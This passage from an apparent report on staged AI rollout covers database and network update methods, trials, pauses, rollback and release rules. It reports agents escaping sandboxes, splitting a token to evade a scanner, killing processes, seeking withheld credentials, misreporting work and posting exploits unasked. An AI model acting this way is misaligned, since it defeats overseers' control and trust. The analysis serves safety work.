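Nobody has published how long Lemkin's project was in this state. The lasting damage seems to have been small, because he recovered the data after the agent had wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. There is also less evidence than in the other cases. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" was an overstatement for a quickly built test project. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is generated text and does not establish a cause.

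Replit began separating the databases that weekend, and the changeover confused at least one user. In an undated forum post, *Development Database?*, the user described finding live customer data under the label "Development Database" and no production database. Another user replied that Replit had changed the label first and would move existing apps later. Someone who trusted the label might have let the agent experiment on real data.

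Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the live database. But if the agent deletes a column or table in the development database, publishing the app deletes it from the live database too. Publishing has become the hold point, and Replit provides a temporary copy of the live system for testing changes first. Replit also warns that restoring the live database does not restore the app, so a user who restores only the database can end up with old data under new code.

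### Adding states so that neighbouring versions fit

F1, the database Google built for its advertising business, has hundreds of servers that share one store of data and cannot all adopt a new database structure at the same moment. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues) shows how this can corrupt the data when Google adds an index, a lookup table that speeds up searches. A server with the new structure adds a row and an index entry for it. A server with the old structure then deletes the row but leaves the entry, because it has no record of the index. Later searches can return a row that no longer exists.

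Google solved this by adding two states between "no index" and "complete index". In the delete-only state, servers remove index entries but never create them. In the write-only state, they create and remove entries but do not use the index for searches. Jaffray explains that once every server is in the write-only state, Google builds the index for the existing rows, and servers can then begin searching it.

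The definitions of the four states show which pairs can safely run together:

| States in use at the same time | Result |
|---|---|
| No index and delete-only | Safe, because no server creates entries |
| Delete-only and write-only | Safe, because some entries are missing but no server searches the index |
| Write-only and complete | Safe, once Google has added the missing entries |
| No index and write-only | Unsafe, because deleted rows can leave entries behind |
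| Delete-only and complete | Unsafe, because searches can miss new rows |
| No index and complete | Unsafe for both reasons |

Only neighbouring states are compatible, so F1 allows at most two versions at a time, one step apart. Rae and colleagues proved that the method works under this condition, and found two subtle bugs in Google's live system while developing the formal model. One forgotten server, like Knight's eighth, would break the condition, so a rollout using this method needs a way to shut out machines that have fallen behind.

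### One set of rules for each packet

Network engineers can use another method that keeps the old and new versions apart while both are running. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) gives an example similar to moving an AI system before its monitor is ready. A university network has three filters and must block SSH, a type of remote login, for guests and unknown users. At first, filter 1 blocks these logins for both groups, while students pass through filter 2 and staff through filter 3 without restriction. To spread the load, the operator wants to move guests to filter 2 and students to filter 3.

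If the operator moves the guests first, their logins get through, because filter 2 is not blocking yet. If filter 2 starts blocking first, it blocks the students' traffic. The safe order is to move the students, wait for their remaining packets to clear filter 2, turn on blocking there, and then move the guests. Some other changes, such as swapping the roles of filters 1 and 3, have no safe order.

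Reitblatt and colleagues' general solution is to stamp each packet with a version number as it enters the network. The operator first installs the new rules on every switch, but they apply only to packets with the new number. The switches at the network's edge then start stamping incoming packets with that number. Packets already in the network still follow the old rules, so no packet is handled by a mix of old and new. Changing every switch at the same instant would not achieve this, because packets partway across the network would start under the old rules and finish under the new ones.

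The researchers proved that if every packet's path satisfies some condition under the old rules and under the new ones, the condition also holds throughout the update. Checking the start and end is enough, unlike with the inequality D(t) ≤ R(t), because the method ensures that each packet follows only the old rules or only the new ones. The proof does not cover conditions that depend on many packets together, such as whether a link becomes overloaded.

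The switches have to hold both sets of rules for a while, and the operator has to decide when to delete the old set. Sukapuram and Barua (2015) point out in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* that the basic method does not specify how to tell when the last old packet has left or how to recover if the update fails partway.

### Removing permissions in the right order

Permission changes can also cause problems because a server may be using an out-of-date copy of the permissions. Suppose a manager removes a former employee's access to a document, and a colleague then adds salary figures to it. If a distant server receives the figures before the removal, it may show the figures to the former employee, even though both changes were correct and made in the right order.

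Pang et al. at Google described a solution in 2019. Their system, Zanzibar, controls who can open what in services such as Drive and YouTube. When the colleague saves the figures, the application gets a token from Zanzibar that marks a point in time, and stores it with the new version of the document. When someone tries to open that version, the application sends the token back, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the token. It can still use slightly older copies of the permissions for documents that have not changed, which keeps most checks fast.

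The token protects the figures only if the manager removes the former employee before the colleague adds the figures, and only if the application stores the token and returns it. The corresponding rule for AI systems is to withdraw access before adding anything it would expose, and to have a monitor working before granting access that depends on that monitor.

### Moving an agent to new tools

None of these sources applies its method to AI agents, but the methods can be combined. For example, a customer-service agent might issue refunds by writing directly to a company's order database. The company wants to replace this direct access with a tool that sends each refund through a payments service, which caps the amount. The existing monitor can interpret database commands but not calls to the new tool.

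| Stage | Change | What to confirm before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teach the monitor to read both kinds of refund, and teach older software to display and cancel the new kind | Every server has this version |
| 2 | Install the new tool everywhere, but let no agent use it | Test calls from every server reach the monitor and respect the cap |
| 3 | Start new sessions with the new tool, prompt and permissions together, and let existing sessions finish with the old set | No old session is still running or waiting to resume |
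| 4 | Withdraw the agent's access to the database | The old credential fails on every server |
| 5 | Remove the old tool and the monitor's support for it | |

The first two stages follow F1, because every part of the system can handle the new refunds before any agent creates one. The third follows the network method, but keeps versions consistent within each session rather than each packet. Each session uses one of two approved sets of tool, prompt, permissions and monitor, instead of any of the 16 possible combinations of old and new versions. A server should refuse any session whose version it does not recognise, and the new tool should have a new name. If Knight's eighth server had rejected an unfamiliar flag, the company would have missed some orders but avoided the $460 million loss.

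Letting old sessions finish is harder with agents than with packets, because a packet crosses a network in a fraction of a second, while an agent may work for days or schedule a job for next month. The company needs a deadline, after which it ends the remaining sessions or transfers them to staff.

The last two methods also conflict. The network method would let an old session keep its permissions until it finishes, but a company that discovers a stolen credential has to cancel it immediately. Urgent removals should therefore apply to every call, including calls from old sessions. But an agent that suddenly loses access still has a prompt telling it to use the database. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview looked for credentials that Anthropic had withheld, so it is safer to end such a session and restart the task under the new set than to leave it running.

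### When the component is a model

F1's guarantee depends on knowing exactly what a server in each state will do. For example, a delete-only server never creates an index entry, because its code does not allow it. Nobody can write a comparable rule for everything a language model might do. The network proof also starts from a condition that holds under both the old and new rules, but developers have only test results for a model's behaviour, and those cover only a sample of situations.

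If the software is correct, the methods can guarantee that every call the agent in the example makes to the new tool will go through the cap and reach the monitor. The agent may still refund the wrong customer, split a large refund into smaller ones that each fall under the cap, or look for another route to the database.

Small changes to the text given to a model can also affect it in ways that are hard to predict. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a line in the system prompt that told Claude to keep its messages short. The company tested the line internally for several weeks and saw no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and on one of them the line lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Effects of that size are easy to miss. If a model's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, a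 tester would need to run about 3,800 independent tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse, and they overlapped for 12 days. The first reduced how long the model reasoned by default. The second was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug deleted it again on every turn. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version, and to evaluate every system prompt change on each model separately.

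Sessions are also less isolated than packets because one session can leave instructions for later ones. OpenAI's agents, for example, left messages that later agents used in the Hugging Face attack. In the refund example, a new session might find an old session's notes on how to write to the database directly. The model would then be working from old instructions, even though the session's version stamp was correct and every server had the right software. The company would need to search the agent's stored notes and files for references to the old tool before stage 3, and again before stage 5 because old sessions can add more until they end.

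## Limited release, pauses and rollback

Changing a system in stages helps only if the developer can stop between stages. AI companies hold a new model back while they test it, give it to a few people first, pause work that has gone wrong, and sometimes return to an earlier version. These measures all depend on someone noticing a problem in time, and a short trial is likely to miss rare problems.

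### Anthropic's 24-hour test window

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including in coding tools that let a model act with little supervision. Because Mythos Preview had become much more capable during training, Anthropic kept its first usable version out of agent tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours and gave it only to a small test group. During that time, alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel.

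An automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, and in one version researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Other tests measured whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it scored badly on purpose, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. The team replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or Anthropic's root cryptographic keys.

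The team found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic lifted the block after research leaders reviewed the findings.

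Testing during the window missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only when staff used the model for real work. Anthropic attributes this to the automated auditor's difficulty with long sessions, the rarity of the worst behaviours, and a deadline that encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The design also involved a trade-off, because a small test group limits both the damage a model can do and the variety of tasks it is given.

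A longer window would have allowed more sessions, but testers who spent a week on the same kinds of task might still have missed faults that arise in long sessions on networked computers. Anthropic describes the exercise as a coarse check on the most acute risks. It plans to repeat the exercise for future models, with rehearsals on an earlier snapshot and more tests inside the tools that staff use. The window worked as a hold point, but Anthropic had no definitive test for the behaviour that mattered most.

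### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI ran a limited trial of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, letting some staff use it under monitoring. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In the trial, it soon behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then uploaded its work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

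On another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them when its program ran. A control that checks each action separately can approve every step in such a sequence and still allow an outcome that nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour aligned for longer.

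OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases before restoring access, and a model doesn't necessarily repeat its misbehaviour when someone recreates the circumstances, so chance may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI rated the remaining failures as low severity, but that rating is debatable for one of them. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, and the command happened to time out. The damage would probably have been limited to that machine, but only luck prevented it, and the severity of a near miss should depend on the harm it could have caused.

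OpenAI reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring limited access several weeks earlier. How reassuring this is depends largely on the number of sessions, which OpenAI did not report.

### How much a clean trial can show

The formula used earlier for cover-ups by Mythos Preview applies to any trial. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each session, n independent sessions all pass cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this to 5%:

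(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a behaviour never appears in 5,000 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The chance that a trial of n sessions reveals a behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the behaviour's rate per session. For a one-in-a-million behaviour and 5,000 sessions, that is about 0.5%.

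| Sessions in the trial | Highest plausible rate if all are clean | Chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A general release can be far larger than any of these trials. If customers start ten million sessions a day, a behaviour that occurs in one session in a million will appear about ten times a day, although a trial of 5,000 sessions would almost certainly have missed it.

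The rule also helps developers decide how fast to expand. If the next stage has k times as many sessions as the clean trial, the expected number of incidents could be as high as 3k. A developer who doubles the number of sessions risks up to about six incidents, and one who multiplies it by ten risks up to about 30. Going from 5,000 sessions to five million takes about ten doublings but only three tenfold steps, so doubling takes longer unless each stage is very short.

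Real trials provide less evidence than these figures suggest. Fifty employees who each run 100 similar sessions provide less evidence than 5,000 independent sessions would. If a monitor detects only half of the incidents, the highest plausible rate doubles to 12 in 10,000. The count also restarts after every substantial fix, because the earlier clean sessions came from the model before it was changed. Later users may also ask for different things than the trial's users did, and running more trial sessions does not correct for that difference.

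### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Rolling back is easiest during training, because the developer can discard the faulty version before anyone depends on it. When Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview in February 2026, it lost only three days of training because staff had noticed the bad behaviour soon after it appeared and still had a checkpoint without it. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack until late in training, when rolling back would have meant discarding much more work.

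A rollback removes what one model has learned, but the next model can learn it again from the same faulty tasks. By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments (the tasks and software in which a model trains) faster than it could check them. The freeze in April gave it time to change the process. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. The people responsible for each environment used the month to test and repair it, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before Anthropic could use it in another training run. The company suspects this work prevented more serious incidents, though outsiders can't easily check that.

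Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous job, and most had done so by early summer. Setting such criteria in advance makes it harder for a team to declare itself finished because a deadline is near.

Anthropic paused more work after the discovery that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It restarted the environments in groups, and by the end of August most RL was running again, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

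These pauses are in tension with what Anthropic was saying at the time. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own RL pause. It was probably narrower than OpenAI's, since it applied only to higher-risk environments, but Anthropic had evidently found some training that it did not want to continue under the existing protections.

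### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether to resume it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

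Safety and alignment work moved to the more secure environments first, so researchers were studying the models' behaviour before the full training programme resumed. That order makes sense if the results help the company decide whether to restart everything else.

The new arrangements failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses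 training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. This was still an improvement on July, because OpenAI found the escape itself on the same day. But a model can do a lot in two and a half hours, so a safety case also needs to cover what happens after detection.

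OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Accounts differ on when the wider pause began. The Japanese report dates it from 20 September to 1 October, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) also gives its length as 11 days. However, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites. If Condon is right, some frontier work continued for about five days after the escape.

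OpenAI required confirmation that the gap was closed, as well as further attempts to break through the controls, before ending the pause. These conditions are better than a fixed number of days, because the gap could still be open when the time ran out. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

### A faster halt and three stages of review

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research workload that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into an experiment. By design, the models also stop if the system goes down, so a fault in Control Room can interrupt harmless research.

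The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to act. In September, detection and the start of the human check took up to 18 minutes, and a fast switch would not have shortened either. OpenAI has therefore automated the decision in one clear case. If monitoring finds that a model in research has reached the internet, the work stops and security staff are paged. People still have to judge less obvious cases. Stopping a model's output also does not stop a program the model has already started on someone else's computer.

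In November, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* how its protections change as a model moves towards release. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
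| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it isolates models during research because it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It calls the wider access that comes with internal deployment a major change in risk.

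The review before internal deployment therefore matters most, because that is when developers decide whether to lift much of the isolation and rely on the model's good behaviour instead. OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the new model behaves. Anthropic ran similar tests during its 24-hour window and still missed the worst behaviours, so a model that passes them still needs strong monitoring. OpenAI continues to monitor all internal use of frontier models and examines the resulting alerts again before public release.

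### What rollback cannot undo

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

OpenAI reported that its standard evaluations and a small user trial had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It had no release test for sycophancy. To catch the problem, someone had to decide that sycophancy was a fault and measure it. More trial sessions would not have helped, because the behaviour was common and the trial users seemed to like it.

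The rollback returned new conversations to the old model, but it came late for people who had spent several days with the flattering version. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could encourage anger or impulsive decisions, and restoring an earlier model does not reverse decisions people have already made.

Published information is just as hard to take back. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised GitHub submission from its long-running model, but other contestants had already read it. OpenAI lists six later record-breaking entries that cited the submission, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 produced when another company tested that model on the contest. The submission only revealed a better way to train a small model, so little harm followed. An early version of Mythos Preview published more sensitive information, the details of a sandbox exploit. A simulated user had asked it to escape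 from the sandbox and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted the details on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

A developer that rolls back a model can restore its own files, but it cannot take back copies held by other people, stolen weights, messages already sent or money already spent. The developer may also have to undo changes the newer model made to company systems, because otherwise the older model could start with the newer model's files and permissions.

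Rolling back is also a change and has its own intermediate states, as Knight Capital found when it removed its new code. Similarly, restoring an old model without its old monitor could leave the model unmonitored. A company that expects to use rollback should rehearse it with the monitors, tools and stored data that would be in place during a real rollback, and should keep the old monitor for as long as it keeps the old model.

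### Learning from use when some failures cost too much

OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a model to a limited group, learns from its failures, and expands access as the safeguards improve. It reasons that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. The long-running model and early Mythos Preview both support this claim.

Limited release works well when failures are fairly common, easy to notice and do little harm. If a model misbehaves in one session in 1,000, a trial of 5,000 sessions has a 99.3% chance of revealing the problem. A developer who stops the trial at the first incident limits the harm to one failure, whereas a full release with ten million sessions a day would produce about 10,000 failures daily.

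Limited release offers less protection when a single failure could be catastrophic. A trial will probably miss a rare failure, and if the trial does reveal it, the harm has already happened. Rollback cannot stop a self-spreading program that has left the company's network. A model that can detect a trial might also behave well until it gets wider access.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar objection to training. OpenAI's rule was to stop developing a model that had reached its "Critical" level of risk. But by then the dangerous model exists, so the commentary proposes stopping earlier, when further development could plausibly take a model past the threshold. OpenAI met this problem on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, a model already in development, might have critical cyber capability.

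Because developers cannot predict precisely when a capability will appear, a cautious rule that stops training earlier would halt some runs that would have been safe. It could also leave developers with less evidence about how to control more capable models. The objection is still right that stronger containment should come first. A developer that thinks a model might cross the threshold can strengthen the containment before the next stretch of training, which is much better than finding out afterwards that it was too weak.

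Developers can sometimes learn about severe failures from milder ones. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions far more often than clear cover-ups, so even a moderately sized trial could show whether such attempts were becoming more common. This helps only if the mild and severe failures have related causes. A trial would still miss a harmful behaviour that appears without warning.

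Developers can also limit the damage a first failure could do. Anthropic urged the outside partners using Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. That is sensible advice for a trial, but it means the trial provides little evidence about how the model would behave in the excluded settings. Before allowing the model into those settings, a developer needs other evidence, such as realistic simulations and safeguards that have withstood deliberate attacks by the same model.

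## What company policies and laws require before release

OpenAI tightened containment for Astra partly because its policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that dangerous. Other developers have similar policies, and the European Union and California now have rules too. Most of these policies and rules require a check before release. They differ in how much they require for a model that only the developer's staff can use, and few clearly specify what should happen when the safeguards change but the model doesn't.

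### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI assessed Astra under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers risks of severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and one with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards "even during the development of the covered system", whether or not it plans a release.

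High models also have some protection before release, because OpenAI has to apply security controls while it develops them. If the High capability is in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's stated reason is that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk. OpenAI wrote this 15 months before its agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

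OpenAI's policy requires a check of any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold if no existing safeguards report covers the risk. This includes every frontier model meant for release, any internal agent that substantially advances what AI can do, and "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", so the same weights can need a second review. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model might pose a severe risk during development, it selects a checkpoint to assess. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

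The examples of changed conditions are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant features, all of which expand what people can do with a deployed model. Briefly switching off a classifier for a test is not on the list, and it is debatable whether a test counts as a deployment. Yet the framework calls for this kind of test, on a version of the model that almost never refuses.Rigorously checking the final state therefore requires an intermediate state with weaker protection.

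The framework was also unfinished at its most important level, Critical. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. On 1 September, before finishing that revision, it used the 2025 version to designate Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level.

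At the end of September, OpenAI was working on a further framework for training runs and published some early guidelines, which it was still putting into practice. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second person looks for holes in each safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI should activate a plan to pause all training that depends on that safety case. This rule covers a situation the 2025 framework handles poorly, in which the model hasn't changed but its protection turns out to be weaker than believed.

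### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, also used thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among their common features.

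Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adopted in February 2026, no longer makes that promise in the same form. It relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are acceptably safe. Anthropic planned to publish one every three to six months, so their timing depends mainly on the calendar. The reports can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, and describes the monitoring, sandboxes and blocking classifiers around internal use.

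When checks follow a fixed schedule, a company cannot avoid one by deciding that a change was too small to count. But scheduled checks can come late. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published a system card, and a period that short, or a change to the safeguards, could begin and end between two reports. The August report also describes a review before internal deployment, which fills part of this gap.

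Anthropic writes the reports itself and, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, aims to have "credible, independent external parties" review them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request such a review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This is firmer than an aim, but a review of a published report comes after the decisions the report describes.

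The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. The company extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The model's capabilities trigger the review, so removing a safeguard alone does not trigger it.

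### The European code and California's law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering intermediate states in general. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assess the most serious risks along the "entire model lifecycle". They must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the European market, and run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. The code suggests defining trigger points by factors such as training computation, stage of development, who has access, and what tools the model can use. A company could therefore set triggers at the first day of use by staff or the first connection to the internet.

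How much this achieves depends on which trigger points the company chooses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 account of how it meets the European and Californian rules, says the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations. Its examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The second could cover almost anything, but only once someone notices the change. AISI kept running tests with open internet access after its models had become too capable for them, and a trigger that depends on someone becoming concerned would not have helped.

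After release, OpenAI updates its report to the EU if something materially undermines its grounds for accepting the risk. Further post-training could do this, as could new uses or integrations of an unchanged model. OpenAI also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an update. When it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail. This record is useful because, if a justification assumes that a classifier is running, anyone who wants to switch the classifier off can see what else must change.

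The European duties apply to companies that put models on the market, so a research model that a company never releases may not be covered. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they review risks and protections before they release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

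OpenAI's governance framework covers risks from models circumventing oversight when they are deployed externally "and in some cases internally". Its threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, which is lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A developer must follow its published framework, but it largely decides what the framework requires. It must send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another schedule it has told the state about. The law does not require an outside audit. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. On a plain reading, those words refer to the model and not to the software around it.

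| Text | What triggers a check | Unreleased versions covered | Who checks | Does a change in access or safeguards count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A deployment that might cross a capability threshold | Some internal agents, selected checkpoints, all Critical models | OpenAI | Yes, if deployment conditions change significantly |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Mainly a reporting schedule | Some internal models | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | It would normally appear in the next report |
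| Google DeepMind's framework | A capability level | Models that could speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use | Google DeepMind | Not by itself |
| EU code | Release, and trigger points the company chooses | Potentially all stages, for models headed to market | The company, often with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office receives the report | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk |
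| SB 53 | Release, or a decision to use a model extensively inside the company | Models in internal use | The company; the state receives summaries | Only if the company's framework says so |

All of these rules are hard to apply to OpenAI's July tests, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model and the tests were not ordinary use by staff. SB 53 required OpenAI to have a way of managing risks from internal use, but none of these rules clearly required a new check on the day OpenAI ran the model without its usual safeguards. BS 5975, by contrast, gives contractors a procedure to follow when someone wants to remove temporary supports.

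### A wait before the next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, and argues that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

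During the wait, the new model would not yet be used to develop its successor. This is a sensible point to pause, because a fault in a model that writes training code or builds monitors could persist after the model is replaced. Testers would have at least 60 days, compared with the 24 hours Anthropic took to review Mythos Preview before wide staff use. They would need to use that time for varied, closely monitored work, not just more of the same simulated audits.

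The slowdown from a waiting period is easier to estimate. If a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days and each one depends entirely on help from the last, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 240 days and cut the pace by a quarter. A 90-day wait would cut it by a third. The actual slowdown would be smaller because staff could keep using the older model during the wait.

Much would depend on how legislators define "much stronger". Five upgrades that each improve a model by 15% would roughly double its ability (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), but none of them might trigger a wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would solve this. Legislators would also have to specify when the wait begins. If it begins at the end of training, a developer could use a late checkpoint for research before then.

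David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable for the parts of the plan with fixed costs, such as outside testing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It applies less to the wait, which would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to look closely at the thresholds and exemptions, but it doesn't show whether the rule would prevent harm. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered its own starting point for shared safety standards, while stressing that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

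*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also voluntarily paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. The pause protects the public from product faults in those models. But unless Anthropic also limits training and staff use, it lengthens the period when a powerful model exists only inside the company, the period that worried METR.

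### The cost to research

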